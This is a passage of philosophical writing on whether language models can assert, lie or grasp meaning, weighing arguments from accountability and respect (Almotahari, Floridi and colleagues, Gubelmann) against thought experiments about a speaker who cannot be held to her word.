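Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models lack respect for their listeners. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, which is a way of respecting them, and we owe respect in return to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to language models, he argues, so they aren't cooperative speakers. He concludes that they can't assert anything, and that this casts doubt on whether they understand what their words mean. The inference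 that uncooperative speakers can't assert needs defending, since Ana shows Ben no respect when she lies to him and still asserts that the museum is open. Perhaps a speaker must at least be capable of respecting the listener to assert something.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that nobody behind a chatbot can take over responsibility for what it appears to tell people. We must then either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or deny that they assert anything, which would mean accepting that we are badly mistaken in thinking that they speak.

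Floridi and colleagues hold that meaning, as well as assertion, requires accountability. They draw on Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, for whom understanding a concept involves giving and asking for reasons, taking on commitments and answering for them to other people. They argue that training can't make a model accountable in this way, because a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for the result. If Alice uses a model to find out the capital of France, she is responsible for any claim she makes with its answer. For this reason, they hold that models can't literally lie. Gubelmann disagrees, arguing that training on human preferences brings models into rule-governed linguistic practices and that this is enough for meaning. Floridi and colleagues answer that models are tools people use within those practices, not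 participants in them.

If they are right, a model can't understand "lie" any more than it can understand "dog". One reply is that people can understand things they never do. A woman who has never told a lie can know exactly what Ana did. But she could lie if she chose to, and other people hold her to her word every day, so her example is too weak to support the reply.

Suppose instead that an illness has left her able to hear and think but not to speak, write or signal. She can't assert anything, and nobody can hold her to anything. She overhears Ana tell her sister that the museum is closed and then tell Ben that it is open. She understands that Ana has lied. So a person can understand lying at a time when she isn't accountable.

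A defender of the argument could reply that she learned the concept earlier, when people did hold her to account. This is plausible, since children learn about lying partly by trying it and getting caught. But the argument is then about how one has to acquire understanding rather than what understanding is, and that claim needs evidence. People blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from those who can see, and a model might similarly learn about commitment from the writing of people who keep and break their word. The comparison is imperfect, because it is unclear whether a model has any experience like that of being held to a promise. Still, a language may need some speakers to answer for their words without needing all of them to.

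An observer can therefore judge whether Ana was sincere without asserting anything. But a person who follows the instruction "be honest" compares what she is about to say with what she believes, and a model may have no belief of its own that stays stable from one prompt to the next to compare its answer with.
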